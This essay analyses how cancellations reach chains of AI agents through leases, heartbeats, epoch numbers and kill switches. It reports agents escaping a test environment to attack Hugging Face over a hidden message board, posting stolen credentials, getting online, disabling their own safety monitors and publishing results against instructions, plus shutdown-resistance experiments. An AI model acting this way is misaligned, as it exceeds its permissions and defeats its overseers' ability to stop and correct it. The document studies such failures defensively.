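Deleting every note about the tables would keep them out of search results, but it would also erase the director's reason for dropping them. If the reason was that oak had become too expensive, an agent without that record might suggest oak tables again in the autumn. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that a new session will propose rejected approaches again if the handover note doesn't list them. Deletion can also leave an agent without an instruction it needs. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed as many steps as it had with the wrong one, because it had to work out the right command itself. Correcting the command instead of deleting it avoided this extra work.

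A model can introduce new errors when it rewrites the notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model updated a set of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions in front of it. After ten rounds it could solve only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles together, it still solved every one. The researchers think that early mistakes carried over into later rewrites. These were lessons about solving puzzles, but project notes could deteriorate in the same way. The harm was more direct when a model overwrote old facts with new ones. Wang and colleagues found that it then answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly.

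A safer method is to keep the text of each note and add the period in which it held:

| Note | From | Until | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make oak tables | 2 March | 8 June | Director's order |
| Buy no boards under 2.4 metres | 9 March | 8 June | Oak tables |
| Make chairs | 8 June | No end date yet | Director's order |

When the agent asks what to do now, the program sets aside every note whose period has ended and then searches the rest. When somebody asks why the company bought long boards in April, the program searches the notes that were in force in April.

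In the example with 40 notes, closing all 39 old ones would leave only the switch to chairs, so the agent would be certain to see it. If the program closed only the 19 notes that mention tables and missed the 20 that don't, the agent would retrieve five of the remaining 21 notes, and its chance of seeing the switch would be 5/21, or about 24 per cent. The program can make sure the agent sees the current goal by putting it into every session without a search, but the 20 overlooked notes could still mislead the agent about boards and sawmills.

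It also helps to record when someone wrote the end date. If the director cancelled the tables on Monday and the agent learned of it on Wednesday, the note would show Monday as the end date and Wednesday as the day it was written. Anyone who later looks into a load of oak bought on Tuesday can see that the mandate was stale and that the agent had no way of knowing.

Dates and links only help if someone fills them in. A link is easiest to record when the agent writes the note. In March the agent still has the reason for the long boards available and can add "for the table tops", but if it waits until June, it may have to guess.

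## Mandates that lapse unless they are renewed

Most of the orders described so far stayed in force until a cancellation arrived. In 1958 the US Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, adopted the opposite rule for crews that took off on a warning of attack. They would fly towards their targets but turn back at a set point unless they had received a coded order to continue. The Air Force first called this Fail Safe and later positive control.

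### Positive control

The Air Force wanted its bombers in the air before a Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, but a warning might be false. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Chief of Staff argues that Fail Safe allowed him to launch bombers on a doubtful warning, because no crew would continue to its target without a further order. On 1 March 1958 he told the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC) to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency. He did not want to launch missiles on a doubtful warning, because nobody could turn them back.

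SAC could still recall its crews, and Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that a recall would very probably reach them long before the turning point. Positive control covered any crews that a recall did not reach. Time compared it to the dead man's throttle on a train, which triggers an emergency stop when the driver releases it.

The two rules produce different results when a message gets lost. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. Suppose that 100 bombers take off and that each crew independently has a 95 per cent chance of receiving any message. If the alarm is false and SAC relies on a recall, five bombers on average will fly on to their targets, and the chance that all 100 crews hear the recall is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Under positive control, all 100 turn back even if the radio is dead. But if the attack is real, five crews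 on average miss the "go" order and fly home.

Write p for the chance that a message gets lost and q for the chance that the principal wants the work to stop. As before, a is the harm from stopping wrongly and b the harm from carrying on wrongly. The expected harm from lost messages is then

- q × p × b if the subordinate carries on until told to stop
- (1 − q) × p × a if he stops unless told to carry on

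The second rule does less harm when q is greater than a/(a + b), whatever the quality of the radio. This is the same threshold as for a soldier who doubts a leaflet. Silence should mean stop for a bomber sent on a doubtful warning, because b is so large, but it should mean carry on for a machine that keeps a patient breathing, because there a is large.

Positive control was an instruction, and it depended on the crews to obey it. Burr (2010), in notes to a collection of Air Force films, cites Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who said the aircraft had no electronic device to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. In retrospect, Clawson was amazed at how completely the system relied on the crews' integrity.

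### Leases

A lease is authority that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it, so its holder needs permission repeatedly, whereas a bomber crew needed permission to continue only once. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea for computers that share files. A workstation keeps a copy of a file so that it doesn't have to fetch it every time, and the server must not change the original during the lease without the workstation's approval. With a ten-second lease, the workstation can use its copy for ten seconds and must then check with the server. When somebody installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.

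The server therefore doesn't need an answer from a machine it can't reach. The same reasoning gives a principal an upper limit on the staleness window:

W ≤ r + ε

Here r is the time left on the lease when she decides not to renew it, and ε is the largest possible error between her clock and the clock used to determine when the lease has ended. Suppose the furniture director renews her timber buyer's authority for 24 hours every morning at nine. If she drops the tables at three on Monday afternoon, his authority ends at nine on Tuesday, so he can't sign on Friday, even if her manager is travelling and nobody has told the buyer anything. But the limit applies only to new actions, not to any that have already passed their commit point.

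A holder whose clock runs slow may go on using a lease that has expired by the server's clock, and a server whose clock runs fast may make a change too early. The opposite errors are less dangerous because they only cause unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton subtract an allowance for clock error, and for the time the lease spends in transit, from the term the holder may use. The two clocks needn't show the same time if they run at nearly the same speed, because the server can send the length of the lease instead of its end time.

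The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton use for comparison, worked more like a recall. Its server notified workstations when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it changed the file anyway, and the workstation kept using the old copy until it next contacted the server. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

Short leases require more messages than long ones, but the increase can be small. Gray and Cheriton calculated from measurements of their own system that a ten-second lease on unshared files would cut the traffic needed to keep copies current to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time they used a copy. The server's total traffic would be 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never ended. People need longer terms, because a director can't approve her buyer's work every ten seconds.

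Some recent proposals for AI agents use the same idea. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol for delegation between agents that relies on access tokens lasting less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system to a later version. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, adds the rule that a credential passed to a child agent can't expire later than its parent's. Without this rule, an orchestrator whose credential expires in an hour could give a subagent one that lasts a week. Yakung's document is one person's draft that no standards body has adopted.

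### Heartbeats and false stops

A heartbeat is a regular signal from a superior, and the subordinate must stop if the signal stops arriving. It works like a very short lease that the superior keeps renewing. Since any message may get lost, a designer has to decide how many heartbeats a subordinate can miss before it must stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 agents each receive a heartbeat every ten seconds and that one in a hundred gets lost, independently of the rest. Together the agents expect 86.4 million heartbeats a day. If an agent stops after m misses in a row, the number of agents that stop by mistake each day is about

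86,400,000 × 0.01ᵐ

| Misses before an agent stops | Longest staleness window | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | About 86 a day |
| 4 | 40 seconds | About 6 a week |
| 5 | 50 seconds | About one in four months |

Each extra miss allowed lengthens the window by ten seconds and, if losses are independent, divides the number of false stops by a hundred. But if a network fault blocks the sender's messages for a minute, all 10,000 agents stop, whichever row of the table the designer chose. Under the five-miss rule, one such fault a year would cause 10,000 false stops, compared with about three from independent losses.

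*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes a stricter scheme. A leader starts each heartbeat and the devices relay it to their neighbours. A device needs the current heartbeat to obtain the next one, so a device that is offline for one whole period can't obtain any later heartbeat. This makes sense for equipment that a thief may have taken and opened, but a furniture company that applied it to its buyers would have to reappoint any buyer who was out of reach for an afternoon.

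### Heartbeats in a hierarchy

In a chain, the staleness window depends on whose heartbeat each agent relies on. If each level renews only the level below it, and every agent tolerates 30 seconds of silence, the delays add up. When the director's signal stops, the orchestrator continues for up to 30 seconds. It may send its subagents a heartbeat just before it stops, so they can continue for another 30. Four levels down, the window is up to 120 seconds. In general, it is up to d × w for an agent d levels down, where each level tolerates a silence of length w.

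Alternatively, the director's computer can sign a dated proof, which every level passes down unchanged. Each agent judges the proof's age by its date, so all of them stop within 30 seconds, plus clock error, however long the chain is.

Relaying loses more proofs, because each one can be lost at any hop. If each of four hops loses one message in a hundred, about 3.9 per cent of the proofs never reach the bottom. With 10,000 agents at the bottom that stop after three misses, false stops rise from about 86 a day to about 5,000. To reduce them, the designer can allow more misses or send each proof by two routes.

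### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies heartbeats to AI agents whose orchestrator has been shut down while they still hold valid access tokens. The scheme works in three steps:

1. At regular intervals, the parent agent signs a short statement containing the number of the current time period.
2. When a subagent asks a service to do something, it attaches the latest of these heartbeats and adds its own signature.
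3. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the subagent belongs to that parent, and uses its own clock to see whether the heartbeat is recent enough.

The service needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can refuse an orphan even while cut off from the rest of the network. The subagent doesn't have to cooperate. Deochake injected an instruction telling one subagent to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It made ten more attempts after its parent's shutdown, and all of them failed.

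The window is at most

W ≤ W_max + Δ + ε

W_max is the greatest age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. When the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the window but makes the service refuse legitimate agents.

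The limit also assumes that nobody can steal the parent's signing key. Deochake protects the key by keeping it in a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that uses a key without revealing it. A thief with the key could produce fresh heartbeats indefinitely. To stop them, the operator would have to contact every service to replace the stored public key, and would face the same delivery problems as with an ordinary cancellation, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

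In a test, five agents running on GPT-4o mini made 48 tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after their orchestrator's shutdown and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. Deochake's headline figure, a window 90 times shorter, compares 40 seconds with that hour. The ratio would be much smaller against five-minute tokens, although those need regular contact with the issuing server.

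Another test had 49 agents at four levels. After Deochake stopped the one at the top, services refused all the others within 16 seconds, which was inside the 20-second limit. The lowest agents lost access no later than the ones above them, as they should if services check the heartbeats of every level. The checking procedure in the paper covers only the immediate parent's heartbeat, but Deochake says elsewhere that the number of signatures to check grows with depth. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, although the limit was 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, but a guaranteed maximum shouldn't be exceeded even by this small amount.

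In a simulation where 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Deochake attributes this to runs of four missed heartbeats, but if losses were independent, such runs should account for only about 0.01 per cent of requests. When 1 per cent of heartbeats were lost, no agent missed two in a row, yet about one request in 10,000 still failed. Both results would make sense if some agents missed their first heartbeat and so had none to show. If that is the cause, an orchestrator could avoid most of these refusals by giving each new subagent a heartbeat along with its task.

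Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, ran the tests on a workstation and on simulated networks. Nobody seems to have published results from agents spread across several real data centres.

Even a perfect version would solve only part of the furniture director's problem, because the heartbeat proves only that the orchestrator's program is running. If the director cancels the tables and the orchestrator never reads her message, the program will keep sending valid heartbeats and the subagents will keep buying oak. The scheme stops orphans, but it can stop stale mandates only if the heartbeat also depends on something the director controls, such as a record of current projects that the program must check before it signs each heartbeat.

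### Epoch numbers

An agent can also find its lease valid and then act after it has expired. Suppose a purchasing agent checks its lease with two seconds left, spends three minutes drafting a contract and then sends it. The contract still goes through if only the agent checks the lease.

The receiving system can prevent this with an epoch number, a counter that the principal raises each time the mandate changes. The furniture company's order for tables carries the number 7, and the order for chairs that replaces it carries 8. The payment system stores the highest number it has received for that project and rejects anything lower. An agent that doesn't know about the order for chairs still submits the number 7, and the payment fails. This works without a clock. However, each project needs its own counter, or the switch to chairs would also block the purchase of oak for another manager's floors.

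The agent no longer has to be notified of the change, but the payment system does, since it acts as the fence that Zhu and Wang found necessary. The principal still has to deliver a cancellation, but to a few payment and ordering systems instead of 10,000 agents. When a new mandate replaces the old one, its first order can carry the new number. If the director drops the tables without replacing them, there is no new order to carry the number, so she must send it herself. A sawmill that accepts orders by email and ignores the number gets no protection.

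Restoring an agent from a backup can bring back an old number. A purchasing agent restored from a copy made in March, for example, still has March's credentials. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat a restored agent as a new one, with a new number and a new decision about its permissions, even if its code is identical to the old version's. They also require a check against current records at each protected action, so an agent that was offline during a revocation fails the check when it comes back, as does anything it has created. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases. This shows that the rules are consistent, but it doesn't show how an outside supplier's software would behave.

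### Asking before an irreversible step

In a check-in, the subagent asks a superior, rather than a machine, whether its task still stands. It does this before each irreversible step and doesn't proceed without an answer. This is far less trouble than asking before every step. A buyer who requests 40 quotations and signs three contracts needs to ask only three times.

The design in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. A subagent can pause at any point and send the orchestrator its progress, the change it requests and the evidence for that change. The orchestrator then revises the task or stops the subagent. In many other systems, the orchestrator can revise a task only when the subagent has finished. Feng and colleagues show that if a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in a subagent's run of at least H steps, and the orchestrator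 must act within δ steps to limit the damage, the chance that the run ends in time is at most δ/H. For a run of 50 steps and a limit of five, the chance is at most 10 per cent.

Feng and colleagues report that their design raised task success by an average of 9.1 per cent over the best alternative on three benchmarks. They did not test cancelled tasks. Their subagents ask for help when they meet an obstacle, such as an unclear task or a missing tool, but a subagent with a stale mandate may not meet one. If the sawmill is friendly and the price is good, the buyer sees no reason to call. A fixed rule therefore has to require the check-in at that step, whether or not the subagent has doubts.

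The question also has to reach the director or a record that she keeps up to date, because an orchestrator that hasn't received the cancellation will confirm the old task. She may still change her mind between answering and the signing of the contract, but that gap may last a minute instead of four days.

### The price of stopping on silence

Each false stop wastes some work, and the loss is greatest when the mandate lapses halfway through a job such as moving customer records. An agent can avoid this by renewing its lease before starting any step it couldn't finish in the time left.

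A principal can't use a short lease with a subordinate who is out of contact for longer than the lease lasts. If the sloop Peacock's orders had lapsed 120 days after she left New York in January 1815, she would have turned for home on 23 May, more than a month before she fired on the Nautilus. But she would have spent much of those 120 days reaching the Indian Ocean, and if the war had continued, her departure would have helped the British.

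An enemy can exploit the rule too. Anyone who could jam SAC's radio during a real attack could have sent its bombers home. Under Deochake's recommended settings, an attacker who blocks heartbeats for 40 seconds freezes every agent below the orchestrator. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats in advance, allowing a grace period or using a second route, and says that these measures don't weaken safety. A second route need not weaken it, but an agent that holds an hour's worth of heartbeats in advance can keep working for an hour after its orchestrator is shut down, unless the operator can reach the services to change the key. A grace period also lengthens the time an agent can keep working after a shutdown.

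The last drawback, which is harder to measure, is that renewal can become a habit. The lease then stays in force and nobody asks whether the work is still worth doing. A director who approves 30 renewals every morning may do so without thinking about them. Gray and Cheriton noticed a similar problem in computers. A workstation that renews its leases before they run out will keep renewing them while it is idle and nobody is using the files.

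### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause gives a law an end date so that legislators have to decide whether to keep it. The USA Patriot Act of October 2001, which widened the government's powers of surveillance, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It set new end dates for the other two and then extended them several times with little change.

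Congress eventually gave one of those two, the provision on business records, a more serious review. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had relied on it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In June 2015 Congress let the provision lapse briefly, then restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and the Senate failed to agree on another extension.

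The end date alone had produced mostly routine extensions. Legislators passed the reform when they had new information about how officials were using the power, although the deadline probably helped, since opponents of the old programme could end it by doing nothing. This case gives reason to doubt that a renewal date guarantees a review, though one statute can't show how sunset clauses work in general.

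The law that governs Britain's armed forces lapses after a year unless both Houses of Parliament approve an order continuing it, and after five years unless Parliament passes a new Act. The annual vote is usually a formality, but the new Act gives members a chance to amend the law.

The furniture company could do something similar. Its software could automatically send heartbeats every ten seconds, but only while the director had confirmed within the past month that she still wanted the tables. To confirm, she would have to look at what the agents had spent and write down why the project should continue. If she cancelled the tables, the heartbeats would stop within seconds. If she had lost interest without cancelling, having to confirm each month would give her a reason to notice. Delivering cancellations faster would not help in that case, because she had not sent one.

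## What stale mandates could do in organisations run by AI

The furniture company's stale mandates would leave it, at worst, with unwanted oak and six empty lorries. A bank, a power company or an army that let AI agents manage other agents would have more to lose. The argument that stale mandates could contribute to serious harm in such organisations has five premises:

1. The organisations will run a great many agents.
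2. The agents will work on assignments that last for days or weeks.
3. Agents will pass parts of their work to other agents, and no person will keep track of it.
4. Their actions will be fast, and some will be irreversible.
5. The people in charge will believe that an order has taken effect once they have given it at the top.

If all five premises hold, a principal could cancel an operation, assume it had ended, and discover from the resulting damage that it had continued. Nobody seems to defend the argument in this exact form, but each premise has some support, mostly from events at OpenAI in 2026.

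### Evidence for the premises

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that an agent that keeps working after an order to stop is dangerous, and more so when agents can work together. Its main example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents therefore already run in large numbers, but a hierarchy of a thousand agents is still a projection. The agents in this incident were supposed to be working separately on tests, and OpenAI's technical report on it says that the company's models normally launch only a small number of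 subagents.

The second premise is true of at least one system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, and says that such models may act over days or even weeks. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training the model to remember them helped, so this weakness may shrink.

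Evidence for untracked delegation is less direct. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they left each other notes. One of them posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials there, where agents in later tests could pick them up. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. The agents were sharing help rather than handing out tasks, but anyone who traced the work through the official assignments would still have missed what they had given each other.

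The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A smaller incident shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's chat app, but the model also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other developers had already seen the method and were using it in their own work.

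The fifth premise has the clearest example. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything running on the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. It then found another saved version of a model from that family, which it shut down on 29 July. Anyone who trusted the earlier reports was wrong for up to six days. OpenAI describes this version as "low-traffic", so the case supports the premise but doesn't show that the mistake did any harm.

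The attack was much more serious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "the most severe event we've seen", according to Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow*. But OpenAI still wanted the tests done, so this was not a stale mandate, although the agents went far beyond what it had asked for. The evidence so far shows that agents can do serious damage and that a shutdown can be incomplete without anyone noticing, but no documented case yet involves both.

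### A training run that did not stop

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

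The direct harm was slight. The agent used its access to send questions to an outside chatbot, including 18 after it had established that the route worked. It didn't defy anyone, since there is no sign that it received an order to stop. OpenAI had decided in advance what should end the run, much as Bathurst did for Pakenham, but the mechanism for stopping it failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Some of the delay may therefore have come from people who were unsure what had been decided.

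### How many actions fit into a window

Two and a half hours is a short staleness window by the standards of the sloop Peacock, but the length of a window says little about harm unless the rate of work is known. The number of actions after a cancellation is

A = n × r × W

where n is the number of subordinates, r is the number of actions each takes in an hour and W is the window in hours.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour and stop six minutes after the cancellation. They take 1,000 × 60 × 0.1 = 6,000 actions after it. Ten people who each take five actions an hour and carry on round the clock for two days take 10 × 5 × 48 = 2,400. The agents take two and a half times as many actions in 1/480 of the time. To take no more actions than the people, the agents would have to stop within 2 minutes 24 seconds. If they took as long to stop as OpenAI's training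 run did, they would take 150,000 actions.

Most of those actions might be harmless, such as opening a file or reading a price. If one in 1,000 of the agents' actions is irreversible, and one in 20 of the people's, the agents' six-minute window contains six irreversible actions and the people's two days contain 120. A principal should therefore count only the actions that pass a commit point. She can also limit them directly. A payment system that accepts at most ten payments a minute from a project will let through no more than 60 in six minutes, however many agents are trying to pay.

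OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack and wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. A person who needs three minutes to acknowledge an alert is too slow to be such a safeguard.

### Ignorance, inertia and resistance

When an agent keeps buying oak after the director has cancelled the tables, she can't tell why from the purchases alone. The agent may not know about the cancellation. It may be showing inertia, meaning that it read the message and correctly stated the new goal but carried on with the old work, as some of the trading agents in Menon and colleagues' simulation did when they kept their old shares. Or it may be showing resistance, meaning that it understands the cancellation and tries to stop it from taking effect, for instance by keeping the message from its subagents.

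Better delivery of cancellations fixes ignorance, but not inertia or resistance. Fixing inertia takes exact instructions about what to do with unfinished work, followed by a check on the results. Resistance requires controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a payment system that rejects an old epoch number. These controls also catch ignorant and inert agents, so the director can install them before she knows which problem she has.

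Even in a laboratory, it is hard to tell resistance from confusion. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

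When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. An agent determined to survive should not become more willing to shut down when told how to do it. Much of the apparent resistance probably came from a conflict between the order to finish the problems and a vague warning about a script, although this explains Grok 4's results less well.

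People can lose control of an AI system even if it does not resist them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A chain of obedient agents would fit that description if orders to stop often failed to reach them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit that significant losses of control are already happening in cyberspace and could easily occur in financial markets.

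### Corrigibility

An agent that resists a change of goal may be acting rationally by its present goal. Suppose an agent values only the number of oak tables it makes. It expects to make 500 if it keeps that goal and none if the director switches it to chairs. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the switch by any means that reduces its output by fewer than 500 tables. Explaining that the director wants chairs won't help, because the agent gives no weight to what she wants.

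Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a system without this incentive. They call an agent corrigible if it

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new systems or modifies itself.

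The last condition allows a corrigible agent to create other agents only if they are corrigible too. Without it, an orchestrator could stop as soon as the director told it to, yet leave subagents running that nobody could stop.

Soares and colleagues tested one design in a small mathematical model. The agent acts, the programmers may or may not press a stop button, and the agent acts again. Its score is U_N, a measure of how well it does its normal work, if nobody presses the button, and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. If U_S is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press. If U_S is too high, it gains by causing one. The design therefore adds a correction to U_S:

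f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here, a is the agent's first action and E is the average score it expects. With the correction, the agent expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any of its normal work to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, the correction also removes any reason to build subagents that can be stopped. In an invented example, an orchestrator can create a subagent that obeys the button or one that ignores it and works slightly faster:

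| Subagent | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction | Corrected score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 |

The orchestrator chooses the second subagent because it scores one point more in either case. It would make the same choice if an unstoppable subagent did a million times more harm, because the correction would grow to match. The orchestrator itself would still shut down as soon as someone pressed the button.

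Later work has not produced a generally accepted solution. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), agents that learn what people want instead of starting with a fixed goal can also disregard a shutdown command if their programmers have made a mistake in describing what there is to learn. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent that meets six requirements, including the one about subagents, but only under several assumptions about its surroundings and its physical design. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down as well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements across a class of environments where the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own rewards.

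Designers might find a way round such results in the assumptions of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out. Under those assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the button. The theorem would not cover an agent that objected to the interference itself.

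Thorstad doubts that these arguments establish a danger of catastrophe. Real agents may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the wish to carry on. His dog, for example, picks up disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. He also argues that known solutions to the shutdown problem make agents considerably worse at their work. His first objection has less force against the argument from stale mandates, which doesn't assume a motive to resist. The timber buyer who signed on Friday, for instance, would have stopped on Monday if anyone had told him.

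### Whether AI chains are easier to recall

A company may still find its agents easier to recall than its staff. It can send them all the same message at once, whereas the Japanese high command allowed twelve days for its cease-fire order to take effect in New Guinea. It can also search their logs to see which agents received which tasks, and withdraw their credentials centrally. Agents also have no military honour to defend and no fear of execution if they surrender.

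OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how powerful these tools are; an army has no comparable way to make its soldiers unable to act. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day they blocked the hacking test from running. They then locked away the research models' weights, the numbers without which no copy of them can run.

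But each advantage has a limit. A broadcast reaches only the agents on the list, and OpenAI's earlier count had missed the version it shut down on 29 July. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a company may not control all of them. These data centres are also built to keep running when any one part fails.

Complete logs can also be too long to read in time. Altman said that OpenAI was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A company can't assume that its logs are complete, either. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

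Central credentials help only if the agents have no others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were using its users' credentials. OpenAI could not cancel these itself, so it had to contact Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key left over from the earlier attack and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Even if every existing credential had been cancelled, they could have made new ones until OpenAI replaced the key.

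AI agents' lack of pride and fear is an advantage, but inertia can have the same effect. People also work slowly enough to hear about a cancellation informally, and a quick agent may not. A buyer who takes five actions an hour has time to hear in the canteen that the tables have been cancelled, and he will probably ask his manager before he signs anything.

On balance, AI chains should be easier to recall when one organisation runs all the agents and controls every system where their actions become final. The principal loses much of that advantage once the work involves other companies' computers, borrowed credentials or outside suppliers, but the agents still act just as fast.

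### Kill switches and drills

American politicians have concentrated on who may give the order to stop. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Neither bill would by itself ensure that an order to stop reached every subagent. An executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed on 18 September comes closer to addressing this, because it directs officials to check regularly that a kill switch works, as Stan reports.

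Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", especially for national security and critical infrastructure. In a drill, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped working and can no longer reach any system. It has to test the agents together, because testing one agent won't reveal what it has passed on to others. The furniture company could place a harmless order for one plank, cancel it halfway through, after the orchestrator has delegated it, and see whether the plank still arrives.

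### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. If it has no radio link, or an enemy is jamming the link, activation is its commit point.

Diplomats dealt with a simple version of this problem in 1907. A mine can't be given an order to stop when a war ends, so the Hague Convention on submarine contact mines banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also required each country to do its utmost to remove its own mines once the war was over.

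The US Department of Defense takes a similar approach in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023. Testing must show that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator before continuing. Paul Scharre, who worked on the original policy, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. A weapon that works properly could do the same if it were still carrying out a cancelled order.

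Suppose an army launches drones ten minutes before a cease-fire, with enough fuel for thirty minutes, and then loses contact with them. They could go on attacking for twenty minutes after the cease-fire began. If the army knows at launch when the cease-fire will begin, it can set the drones to stop then. Otherwise, it can put them under positive control, as Strategic Air Command did with its bombers, so that they turn back unless they receive an order to continue.
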